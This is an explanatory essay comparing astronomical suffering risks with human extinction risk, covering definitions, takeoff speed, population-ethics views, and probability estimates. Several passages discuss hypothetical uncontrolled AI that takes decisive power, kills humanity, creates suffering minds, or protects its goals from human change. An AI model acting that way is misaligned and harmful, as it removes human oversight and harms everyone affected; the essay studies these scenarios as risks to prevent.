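# Suffering risks compared with extinction risk, and how the speed of AI takeoff affects them

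## What suffering risks, extinction risks and takeoff are

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out, whether or not other life or machines carry on afterwards. People who study the long-term future discuss the two together because an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people might kill everyone, and might also run enormous numbers of minds that suffer. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People disagree about whether a fast takeoff makes either disaster more likely, and the arguments are easy to confuse because each of the three terms is used in more than one sense.

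### Scope and severity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts bad events on a grid by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, which can be one person (personal), a region or group (local), everyone alive, many generations, or all or almost all future generations (pan-generational). Severity is how badly the event harms each of those people, which can be imperceptibly, endurably or crushingly. A crushing harm is death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. The grid leaves out a third dimension, probability.

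Bostrom defines existential risks as those that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Their severity is at least crushing and their scope at least pan-generational. Human extinction is one of four kinds of existential risk. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently before reaching technological maturity, reaches maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, or reaches it in good condition but later comes to ruin.

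Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly enough that it would continue even if people turned themselves into something biologists no longer called *Homo sapiens*. He also classifies a world in which unconscious machines have replaced people as flawed maturity rather than extinction. The comparison with suffering risks needs a narrower sense of "extinction" that counts people dying out as extinction even if an AI then settles the galaxy.

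Bostrom extends both axes in brackets at the edge of the chart, adding "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He explains in a note that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death or nonexistence, but he leaves the hellish column empty. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor filled it in on a smaller grid in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by analogy with fates that people already judge worse than death. They put extended torture followed by death at personal scope, and a "global hellscape" at global scope, one column past extinction.

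In a conference talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel ranked s-risks highest in both scope and severity. (The Center, then called the Foundational Research Institute, is a research group that works mainly on these risks.) He pointed out that this alone doesn't make preventing them the top priority, because priority also depends on how probable the risks are, how much anyone can reduce them, and how many people already work on them.

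### How much suffering counts

Daniel's definition requires suffering to be both severe and on a "cosmic" scale, vastly more than Earth has seen. Sotala and Gloor use the same definition, but with "astronomical" in place of "cosmic". In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann takes this scale to mean several orders of magnitude more than current suffering, so he does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already materialized.

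A civilisation that spreads into space could easily meet the test of quantity. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives a figure of about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020. Fifty years at that rate, which overstates the past half-century, comes to 3.5 trillion animals. The tormented minds around one star would outnumber them nearly 3,000 to one. Wild animals would raise the historical total by an unknown amount, but a civilisation that could settle one other star could presumably settle many. So a future that goes very well for almost all its inhabitants can still contain an s-risk in Daniel's sense.

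A later definition adds a further condition. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016, last edited in 2019), defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant" amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The definition counts only suffering that somebody could do something about, so it excludes even vast suffering in parts of the universe that nobody can influence.

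Under this definition, whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on how much suffering one expects in the future. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Someone who sees a 1% chance of a future with 10³⁰ suffering beings, and expects almost no suffering otherwise, expects 10²⁸ sufferers. The extra 10²⁵ is a thousandth of that, which is hardly significant. For a more hopeful person who expects 10²⁴ sufferers, the same event adds ten times that number and so counts as an s-risk. The advantage of this relative definition is that any event that meets it will matter to people who prioritize preventing suffering, provided that prevention is possible. A definition that compares events with the suffering in Earth's history can include events that make little difference to the total.

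The definitions also differ on severity. Daniel requires severe suffering and DiGiovanni intense suffering, but Althaus and Gloor set no minimum, so mild suffering might qualify if enough beings endured it. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, has a wiki entry that once counted a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences as an s-risk, but the revised entry requires the suffering to be intense.

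Writers who call s-risks likely and writers who call them very unlikely may disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as one. The online text *Concerns about Suffering on a Gigantic Scale* says the likelihood depends in large part on the definition. Some future suffering is very likely, and there could be vastly more of it than Earth has seen simply because there could be so many more individuals. DiGiovanni thinks s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but he says this only of the worst ones.

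### Prolonged suffering among people now alive

S-risks are also much larger in scale than what many people will think of when they first hear the term. They will think of long suffering for themselves and those they know, for example under a cruel regime that has AI or in the power of an AI that keeps them alive and in pain. If all eight billion people now alive suffered for fifty years, the total would be 4 × 10¹¹ person-years, far more than in any war or famine in history. On the extended grid, this would be hellish in severity and global in scope. But if each of the 10¹⁶ sufferers around a single star suffered for only one year, the total would be 25,000 times as large, and only suffering on that larger scale is by definition an s-risk.

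The two can overlap if lives become long enough. Eight billion people in torment for a billion years would make 8 × 10¹⁸ person-years of suffering, which is astronomical. Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated beings that can fare well or badly, could also suffer on an astronomical scale, because they could run faster than brains and their owners could copy them. Daniel uses an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded woman by speeding up her time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Her case is hellish but is not an s-risk, because she is one person. It would be an s-risk if a very large population of such uploads suffered the same way.

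*Not all extinctions are equal* separates the value of extinction itself from the suffering that happens during it. If a plague killed everyone over ten agonising years, for example, the suffering in those years would be assessed separately from the extinction. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, likewise treats personal disasters as a separate category from astronomical suffering and extinction. The distinction matters for arguments about takeoff. If a very fast AI would kill people before they could suffer for long, that would limit the suffering of people now alive, but it leaves open what the AI would do with the rest of the galaxy.

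### How the categories overlap

Because one term concerns suffering and the other survival, an outcome can fall under either term alone, both, or neither. The Alignment Forum's wiki gives an example of each. All four examples involve an uncontrolled AI, meaning one that has gained decisive power and pursues goals people did not intend.

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone, then simulates many alien civilisations whose members suffer | The AI fills the universe with human minds in severe suffering |
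| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone and creates no suffering minds | The AI keeps people as pets: it limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

Extinction and an s-risk can both happen, as in the top left cell. Human extinction would not by itself stop an AI from creating other minds, which could suffer. Because the two outcomes can overlap, their probabilities do not simply add up. To use invented figures, if someone put extinction at 20% and an s-risk at 2%, and thought that half of the s-risk probability came from cases where humans go extinct, the chance of at least one of them would be 21%. An AI that is not indifferent to people could also end up in the top row. This could happen through a near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that causes great suffering.

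The bottom-right cell, "neither", covers both good and bad futures. A flourishing future would belong there, as does the example of people kept as pets forever. Those people have lost most of what they could have become, which is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, as are the other three examples.

Whether every s-risk is an existential risk depends on a moral judgement. Daniel presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks but allows an exception for a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Some people would say that such a universe fulfilled humanity's potential despite the terrible suffering, while others would call it a ruin. They differ in their exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that a moral view requires to make up for one unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor explicitly classify their example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings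 among 10³⁵ happy ones as an s-risk but not an existential risk. Bostrom grants that an existential catastrophe need not be bad on balance, and might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. An *incidental* s-risk arises when someone's efficient pursuit of another goal causes suffering as a by-product, and they either do not care about it or will not make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. For example, an advanced AI might run vast numbers of simulated people who can suffer, to learn about human psychology. An *agential* s-risk arises when an agent sets out to do harm. The motive might be sadism or hatred, but it could also be strategic. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to cause suffering on a huge scale to make the other yield, and then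 carry out the threat.

A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. For example, wild animals on many planets might suffer from hunger, disease and predation, as they do on Earth. If people spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental, since it would come from a human project. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he knows of little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

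The boundaries between these kinds of s-risk are not sharp. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists indifference to other groups as a cause of agential s-risks, whereas Baumann treats indifference as characteristic of incidental ones. Baumann presents all his examples as informed guesses, and thinks they may make up only a small fraction of s-risks, most of which nobody has yet thought of. The classification is still useful for asking how takeoff affects s-risks, because the different kinds arise under different conditions. For example, a threat requires someone to threaten, but an indifferent AI could run simulations of people even if it had no rival.

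### Takeoff

When people call an AI takeoff fast or slow, they often mean three separate things at once: how long it lasts, whether AI ability jumps ahead of its earlier trend, and how many powers remain at the end.

In its simplest sense, takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure it from the first AI near human level to one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, while a slow one lasts years or decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer an alternative endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. This could well come later than the first endpoint, since factories and laws change more slowly than software. The same course of events might then count as a fast takeoff if measured to the first endpoint and a slow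 one if measured to the second.

A takeoff is discontinuous if one system's ability jumps well ahead of the earlier trend. For example, say human ability is 100 on some scale and "far beyond human" begins at 200. If the best score has doubled every six months, from 25 to 50 to 100, and reaches 200 six months later, the takeoff is fast but continuous. People could have forecast the date from the trend, and a rival two months behind the leader would score about 159. If the best score had instead risen from 96 to 98 to 100, and six months later one laboratory's new system scored 200 while everyone else reached 102, the takeoff would also take six months but would be discontinuous. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the trend, and the leader would have no near rival.

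The last feature is how power is distributed when the takeoff ends. A singleton is a single power, human or AI, with no rival able to resist it. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or groups equipped with AI hold comparable power. The difference matters for lock-in, a state of the world that lasts for a very long time once entered. DiGiovanni's example is the first AI that can both outcompete other AIs and protect its own goals from later change, including by humans.

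The speed of takeoff does not by itself determine how many powers there are afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff seems more likely to end with many powers, because a company that had built human-level AI would probably license copies for various uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. This is plausible as a tendency, but there could be exceptions. In the first imagined case above, takeoff takes six months, and several laboratories cross the line within weeks of each other. A slow takeoff could also end in a singleton if one state took control of the industry over a decade, or if governments merged by agreement. Bostrom remarks that political units have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to multinational organisations, and that this trend, if it continued, might seem to lead to a singleton, even without a sudden advance in AI.

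Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, is also distinct from the date when human-level AI arrives. Human-level AI could arrive in 2029 and take fifteen years to go far beyond people, or arrive in 2060 and take a fortnight. A policy can also change one without changing the other. If governments halted AI research for ten years, human-level AI would arrive later, but takeoff could be just as fast, or faster if engineers kept building better computers during the halt.

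## Weighing how bad the outcomes are

### From fates worse than death to fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor include a column for outcomes worse than extinction in their grid because a civilisation, like a person, might face a fate worse than ceasing to exist. Their extreme example for a person is torture, but they also cite a study of hospital patients to show that people consider some milder conditions worse than death.

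Emily Rubin, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over who had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that slightly more than half rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor say that a majority also considered it worse than death to depend on a feeding tube or be unable to get out of bed. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by CHIBE, a health economics centre at the university, Rubin says only that a large proportion rated such states as equal to or worse than death.

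She also warns against taking the answers literally. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel. They focus on the one thing that would change and underestimate how far they would adapt. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on end-of-life conflicts, cites a finding that only 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of patients with such an injury said they were.

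Sotala and Gloor have better evidence in voluntary euthanasia, since people who choose it already know what their condition is like. Few people choose it, but the argument needs only some lives to be worse than death. If everyone in a civilisation lived such a life and nobody could escape, it would be better for the civilisation to end. The argument is much less straightforward if only some members suffer, because one person's happiness would then have to make up for another's torment, whereas a patient weighs the good and bad parts of her own life.

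### Three grades of suffering

To deal with mixed cases, Sotala and Gloor start with a crude scale on which a mainly happy life counts as +1, a mainly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. A population of four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones then scores −2 billion, which is worse than nobody existing. They distinguish three grades of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, hellish suffering at some time reaches the scale of an s-risk, even if only a fraction of the population endures it.
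- In a *net suffering outcome*, people with mainly unhappy lives outnumber people with mainly happy ones at some time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live.

One outcome can belong to several grades. Suppose a civilisation has 10¹⁵ miserable people and 10¹⁴ happy ones in its first thousand years, and then 10¹⁸ happy people after a revolution. The first period is a net suffering outcome and probably an astronomical suffering outcome, but the whole history is not a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Without the revolution, the history would be all three.

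The second and third grades depend on the share of lives that are mainly unhappy, regardless of how intense the suffering is or how large the population is. If five of the eight billion people now alive had mainly unhappy lives, the present would already be a net suffering outcome, but not an s-risk.

### What the moral views imply

The table shows whether each grade is worse than an extinction that leaves an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor make roughly the claim in the first row, and the other rows follow from how they and DiGiovanni describe the views.

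| Moral view | Astronomical | Net | Pan-generational net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Not if there is enough happiness elsewhere | Not if later happiness makes up for it | Yes, on the crude scale |
| Rights-based theories | No general ranking | No general ranking | No general ranking |
| Prioritarianism | Yes, if the worst off get enough extra weight | Yes, if the worst off get enough extra weight | Yes, on the crude scale |
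| The asymmetry about creating lives | Yes, if the sufferers' lives are bad overall | Yes, unless the deaths of people now alive weigh more | Yes, unless the deaths of people now alive weigh more |
| Nothing can outweigh extreme suffering | Yes | Yes, if any of the suffering is extreme enough | Yes, if any of the suffering is extreme enough |

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. For them, 10²⁰ happy lives can be as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. They would therefore accept an astronomical amount of suffering if a larger amount of happiness were impossible without it. Sotala and Gloor say classical utilitarians would avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances, but this depends on the crude scale. If sixty people have lives worth −1 and forty have lives worth +10, most people are unhappy but the total is +340.

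Classical utilitarians don't have to put extinction first. Suppose one of them values a flourishing future at +100, an empty universe at 0 and a hellish future at −100. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing gains 1 unit, while moving it from hell to flourishing gains 2. Her priority therefore depends on how likely each disaster is and how much anyone can do about it. DiGiovanni likewise says that on such views the priority depends on empirical beliefs.

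In rights-based theories, suffering can violate rights directly, if people or animals have a right not to suffer needlessly, or indirectly, for example because a mind in torment with no means of escape has lost its autonomy. Sotala and Gloor don't say how these theories would rank an s-risk against extinction, and people who accept the theories could disagree about the ranking. An AI that killed everyone would violate eight billion people's right to life, but people who never come to exist presumably have no rights to violate. On this view, there is strong reason to prevent the killing, but no further rights-based reason to secure a large future population. If the choice were between eight billion killings and the torment of 10¹⁶ future minds, the torment would involve far more violations.

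Prioritarianism is the view that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, and its conclusions depend on how much more. If a thousand people have lives worth +1 and ten have lives worth −10, the plain total is +900. If negative welfare counts twenty times as much, the total is −1,000. A prioritarian who gives enough extra weight to the worst off will therefore choose to prevent s-risks rather than extinction, even if most people in the future would be happy. If an s-risk did come about, she would put ending it ahead of adding more happy lives.

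The asymmetry about creating lives is the view that it is bad to create a person whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create one whose life is good. It doesn't give suffering priority among people who already exist, so someone who holds it can still care a great deal about making them happier, and would want to stop an AI from killing everyone alive today. But she has a strong reason to prevent an s-risk because of the vast number of future people who might suffer, and no similar reason to prevent extinction for the sake of happy people who might have lived later.

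This view is hard to state consistently. If creating Ann with a good life is exactly neutral, then a world without her is as good as one where she exists at welfare level 50, and as good as one where she exists at level 80. The two worlds with Ann must then be equally good, although she is better off in the second. Sotala and Gloor mention versions that avoid the problem, but these make a new life neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire. DiGiovanni describes a milder alternative, in which each further happy life adds less value than the one before, while each further miserable life is just as bad as the last. Very large futures then look worse than small ones with the same proportions of happy and miserable lives.

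A view of happiness with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism also leads to similar priorities. It holds that pleasure is good only because it removes craving and discomfort, and that a tranquil mind lacks nothing. Someone who never exists has no cravings to relieve, so on this view creating happy people has no value in itself.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

The view least favourable to preventing extinction is that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this view from two premises that many people find plausible, although he doesn't claim that anyone should accept the conclusion. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that any number of good lives added to the world can be outweighed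 by adding enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

He also assumes that one can always rank two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. The argument then has two steps:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion. This contradicts the first premise. The same goes for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
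2. Take any number of happy lives. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Rejecting the first could mean accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that there could be human lives so good that they justified creating any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen thinks rejecting the second would help someone argue that the present world is good on balance, since most animals with bad lives may have only slightly bad ones.

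Claiming that not every pair of populations can be ranked helps less, because a weaker conclusion still follows, that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If more than one in a billion billion of them lived a tortured life, there would be more than ten billion such lives.

Mogensen considers the implication for extinction the view's greatest drawback. Somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody ever lived again. He gives two replies. The first is that the threshold could be set at suffering so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. The second is that the view is about which outcomes are better, not what anyone ought to do, so there could be independent reasons to preserve humanity. The first reply is weak for s-risks,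 because in the worst of them great numbers of minds might reach almost any threshold. The second is stronger, because someone can think that an empty universe would be better and still think it wrong to bring one about.

Critics also ask us to imagine a near-perfect paradise with a small hell attached, which on this view is worse than nothing. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), from the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies by comparing this with the repugnant conclusions of rival views. For example, if happiness can always outweigh torment, a large enough paradise would justify a hell of any size. *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, also from the Center, a research group with a suffering-focused outlook, adds that a person in torment is a victim, whereas nobody is worse off if a happy person is never created. It concludes that creating happiness elsewhere does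 nothing to cancel the torment. This will persuade only those who already think that ethics is about solving problems. Someone who thinks a flourishing world is better than an empty one can agree that the empty world has no victims and still think it lacks something valuable.

Intuitions about particular cases are less decisive than they look. Sotala and Gloor cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose joy depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, to express the idea that nothing can outweigh torture. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with the citizens who leave because the city is using the child, which is wrong regardless of how the joy and suffering add up. He imagines instead that the child lives in a far-off country and that rescuing her would require destroying a city that had no part in her suffering. In that case, he no longer has the intuition that the city's joy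 can't justify leaving her there.

Risk raises another difficulty. If even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a tortured life outweighed every benefit, a couple could never permissibly have a child for the sake of the child's happiness. If chances that small don't count, a trillion couples could each take that chance, and at least one child would probably have a tortured life. Mogensen sets this problem aside because it also applies to his first premise, which many opponents of the view accept.

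### The exchange rate

Many people who give suffering extra weight think that enough happiness can make up for it. According to Althaus and Gloor, preventing extinction is good on such a view only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is greater than the view's exchange rate. If *H* and *S* are the expected amounts and *r* is the exchange rate, the future is worth *H* − *rS*, which is positive when *H*/*S* is greater than *r*.

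Suppose the expected future contains 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. At an exchange rate of 10, where one unit of suffering cancels 10 of happiness, the future is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so preventing extinction is good. At an exchange rate of 100, it is worth 95 − 500 = −405, so preventing extinction is bad. People who use different rates may disagree about preventing extinction even if they agree completely about what the future will be like. If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, the exchange rate for it is infinite, and no expected ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough to make preventing extinction good unless the chance of such suffering is zero.

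The expected ratio can differ a lot from the ratio in the most likely future. For example, there could be a 90% chance of a small future with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 10% chance of a huge one with 860 and 41. The expected amounts are again 95 and 5. At an exchange rate of 15, preventing extinction is good on average, even though there is a 90% chance that it would lead to a future worth less than nothing. Althaus and Gloor think that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it.

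A view can also meet the condition without making extinction prevention the top priority. At an exchange rate of 10, replacing certain extinction with the expected future is worth 45 units, but removing all the suffering from that future would be worth 50. Which deserves more effort depends on how much of each people could achieve. The condition also assumes that extinction leaves nothing behind, which may be false if an AI survives.

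In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus proposes to estimate people's exchange rates with a survey. One question would ask them to imagine a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and *X* people in a kind, intelligent civilisation free of involuntary suffering, and to give the smallest *X* for which they would create this world. Someone who answers "one million" wants 10,000 flourishing people for each person who suffers. Althaus suggests including about thirty such questions. If the same people gave high answers throughout, it would make sense to speak of a person's general exchange rate.

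People might not have a single exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Althaus imagines a woman, Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. Althaus also thinks that there are probably no objective units of happiness and suffering, so a ratio means little unless we specify what it compares. If we count the 5 units of suffering in smaller units as 50, the expected ratio falls from 19 to 1.9 and an exchange rate of 10 falls to 1, so the verdict stays the same. But comparing the new ratio of 1.9 with the old exchange rate of 10 would wrongly make preventing extinction appear bad, so two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite verdicts if one of them mixes the units.

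### Knutsson's analysis of risk

In a 2025 analysis, Knutsson compares four supposed risks without adding up totals: personal disasters such as serious illness, a future in which nobody creates new positive value, extinction, and astronomical suffering. He relies on ideas from the ethics of risk rather than a general theory such as utilitarianism. According to these ideas, exposing others to risk always needs a justification. This is harder to give if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed have not consented, or if the benefit goes to somebody else, particularly the decision-maker.

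Knutsson emphasizes what philosophers call a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Speeding to hospital with an injured passenger who will otherwise be in pain for life seems justified, even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. Speeding only to make someone's pleasure more intense would not be justified. He thinks creating happy people is like the second case, because nobody is badly off beforehand.

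This shapes his verdicts on all four:

- *Personal disasters.* There are many ways to reduce them that create little risk for anyone else, such as treating an older person's chronic joint pain.
- *A lack of new positive value.* Knutsson does not regard this as a disaster at all, any more than a lifeless planet is one. An attempt to fill space with happy people would expose others to terrible harm without their consent. The victims would also be different individuals from those who would have benefited, because a bad future and a good one would contain different people.
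- *Extinction.* The deaths and suffering involved are personal disasters, and there could be billions of them. He treats the loss of future happiness as he treats any lack of positive value. A generation that preserves humanity partly for its own sake may also be exposing later generations to harm for its own benefit.
- *Astronomical suffering.* Preventing it doesn't expose anyone to harm for a pure benefit. He expects the main objection to be that other work is more urgent.

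Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction, or promote positive value, only in ways that also reduce large-scale severe suffering or at least don't increase it. He recommends moral improvement, especially greater compassion and caution, and preventing dangerous conflicts. He suggests, for instance, helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which would relieve suffering now and might deter later wars.

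Knutsson's conclusion still leaves strong reasons to stop an AI from killing everyone, since eight billion people would die against their will. But it gives avoiding s-risks almost absolute priority over other aims, which depends on contested premises. Future people cannot consent, so the appeal to consent seems to count against ordinary parenthood as well. Knutsson accepts this, and calls not creating beings an exceptionally effective way to spare them personal disasters. Someone who thinks a good life benefits the person who lives it could accept his example of the driver but deny that having children, or preserving humanity, resembles it.

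Elsewhere Knutsson makes the stronger claims that the best possible population size is zero and that positive welfare doesn't exist. His 2025 analysis doesn't depend on those claims. People who reject them can still accept its principles about consent and about who bears a risk, but they are less likely to agree that losing a good future is not a disaster.

### Moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which of these views is right, and DiGiovanni describes an argument that this uncertainty favours work on s-risks. It may be wise to choose actions that are good on a wide range of plausible views, even if they aren't best on the view one finds most likely. Almost all moral views count severe suffering as bad, but they disagree about what makes a future good. Althaus similarly thinks there are probably many more kinds of future that 99.5% of people would call extremely bad than kinds that 99.5%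 would call extremely good.

The opposing argument, known as the option-value argument, is that moral uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity alive, so that later generations can work out what matters and act on it. This argument depends on who would control the future.

Averaging over moral views gives a result that depends on how the views are put on a common scale. Suppose someone is undecided between exchange rates of 1 and 100, gives each an even chance, and expects the same 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, the future is worth 90 on the first and −405 on the second, for an average of −157.5. If a unit of suffering is worth the same on both instead, the future is worth 90 on the first and 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on the second, for an average of about +43. Preventing extinction is therefore bad on one scale and good on the other,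 given the same beliefs, and neither moral view determines which scale is right.

Sotala and Gloor would prefer not to choose between reducing suffering risks and reducing extinction risk. They propose that people with different values work together on measures that reduce one without increasing the other, or that reduce both. International cooperation may be one such measure. But Althaus doubts that any single measure is the most cost-effective way to reduce both, so people with limited money and time would still have to decide which risk to put first.

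## Estimating how likely the outcomes are

Deciding which risk to put first also requires some view of how likely each one is. The published views on s-risks are all personal judgements, usually in words rather than numbers, and they concern different outcomes:

| Source | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | Severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far | Comparable in probability to extinction |
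| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction | Very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction |

80,000 Hours calls its view a guess. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, which makes it hard to know how likely they are.

One forum writer put the chance of an s-risk at a tenth of the chance of a multipolar outcome, but called this a wild guess. The writer reasoned that a conflict needs at least two sides, and that people would be too weak and disorganised to be much of an adversary for a single dominant AI. This estimate differs from the claim, sometimes made in online forums, that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction. If a multipolar outcome had a 50% chance and extinction had a 10% chance, the writer's guess would put an s-risk at 5%, and the other claim would put it at 1%.

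### The argument for comparable probability

Sotala and Gloor describe many routes to astronomical suffering and argue that some of them are reasonably likely, but they don't put a number on the risk of either suffering or extinction. They start from Bostrom's optimistic argument that a civilisation able to settle space could also make its members' lives worth living, and reply that people often fail to use the abilities they have. For example, when they wrote, an estimated 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

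The rest of their case depends on whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, becomes a singleton. If no singleton forms, competition could shape the future in ways nobody wants. Bostrom imagines a world in which most minds are uploaded brains that work constantly. If anxious uploads worked better than happy ones, companies that kept their workers happy would lose business to those that didn't. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that he is relying on a coincidence between well-being and economic pressure. Advanced technology could also make cruelty easier. Someone playing a computer game today may kill thousands of simulated opponents. If the opponents in future games could suffer, they might far outnumber the players.

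A singleton with the right values could prevent nearly all of this, but one that didn't care about suffering might build worker minds that feel pain, because pain guides behaviour effectively. It might have little reason to give them joy. Sotala and Gloor cite a hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while joy leads people to play and so to build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have no use for workers who built up such resources of their own.

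Even a partly aligned AI could cause an s-risk. A classical utilitarian AI might accept an estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, and so use robots that suffer rather than take longer to design painless ones. Or an AI's makers might tell it to give every living person a planet, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of the eight billion owners wanted to torture people, they could do so on 8,000 planets.

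On this account, the world avoids an s-risk only if a singleton with good values takes charge, or if competition happens to favour happy minds and cruel people stay few or weak. A failure to control AI could cause either extinction or an s-risk, and some routes to an s-risk don't require such a failure. It is therefore understandable that Sotala and Gloor call the two risks comparable.

The argument gives good reason to take s-risks seriously, but it doesn't show that they are about as likely as extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an uncontrolled AI, and that such an AI would wipe out humanity half the time. The extinction risk is then 5%. For an s-risk to be equally likely, the AI would also have to create astronomical suffering half the time, or the other routes to an s-risk would have to make up the difference. Sotala and Gloor describe how these outcomes could happen but don't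 estimate how likely they are.

They also acknowledge that it is very uncertain which minds can suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI might accidentally create vast numbers of suffering minds. There would be far fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

### How the definition changes the estimate

Two people can agree completely about what may happen and still give very different probabilities for an s-risk. Suppose they both accept this invented forecast, in which all the space-settling civilisations are equally large:

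| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and nothing suffers afterwards | 10% |
| Humanity survives but never settles space | 45% |
| A vast, happy civilisation with no severe suffering | 19% |
| A vast, happy civilisation in which one mind in a billion lives in torment | 25% |
| A vast civilisation in which almost everyone lives in torment | 1% |

The last two futures both contain an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition, so the probability of an s-risk is 26%, more than twice the extinction risk. A classical utilitarian would count only the last future as worse than extinction, so she would put the probability of such an outcome at 1%, a tenth of the extinction risk. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torment would put it at 26% or more.

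DiGiovanni also quotes a definition that compares suffering with the amount expected in the future, and it too gives 1%. The last future contains about a billion times as much torment as the one before it, so even at a probability of 1% it accounts for nearly all the expected suffering. The torment of one mind in a billion is negligible by comparison.

The three judgements at the start of this section may therefore conflict much less than they appear to. Sotala and Gloor use a criterion that is easy to meet in a large future, while DiGiovanni and 80,000 Hours give low estimates only for much worse outcomes.

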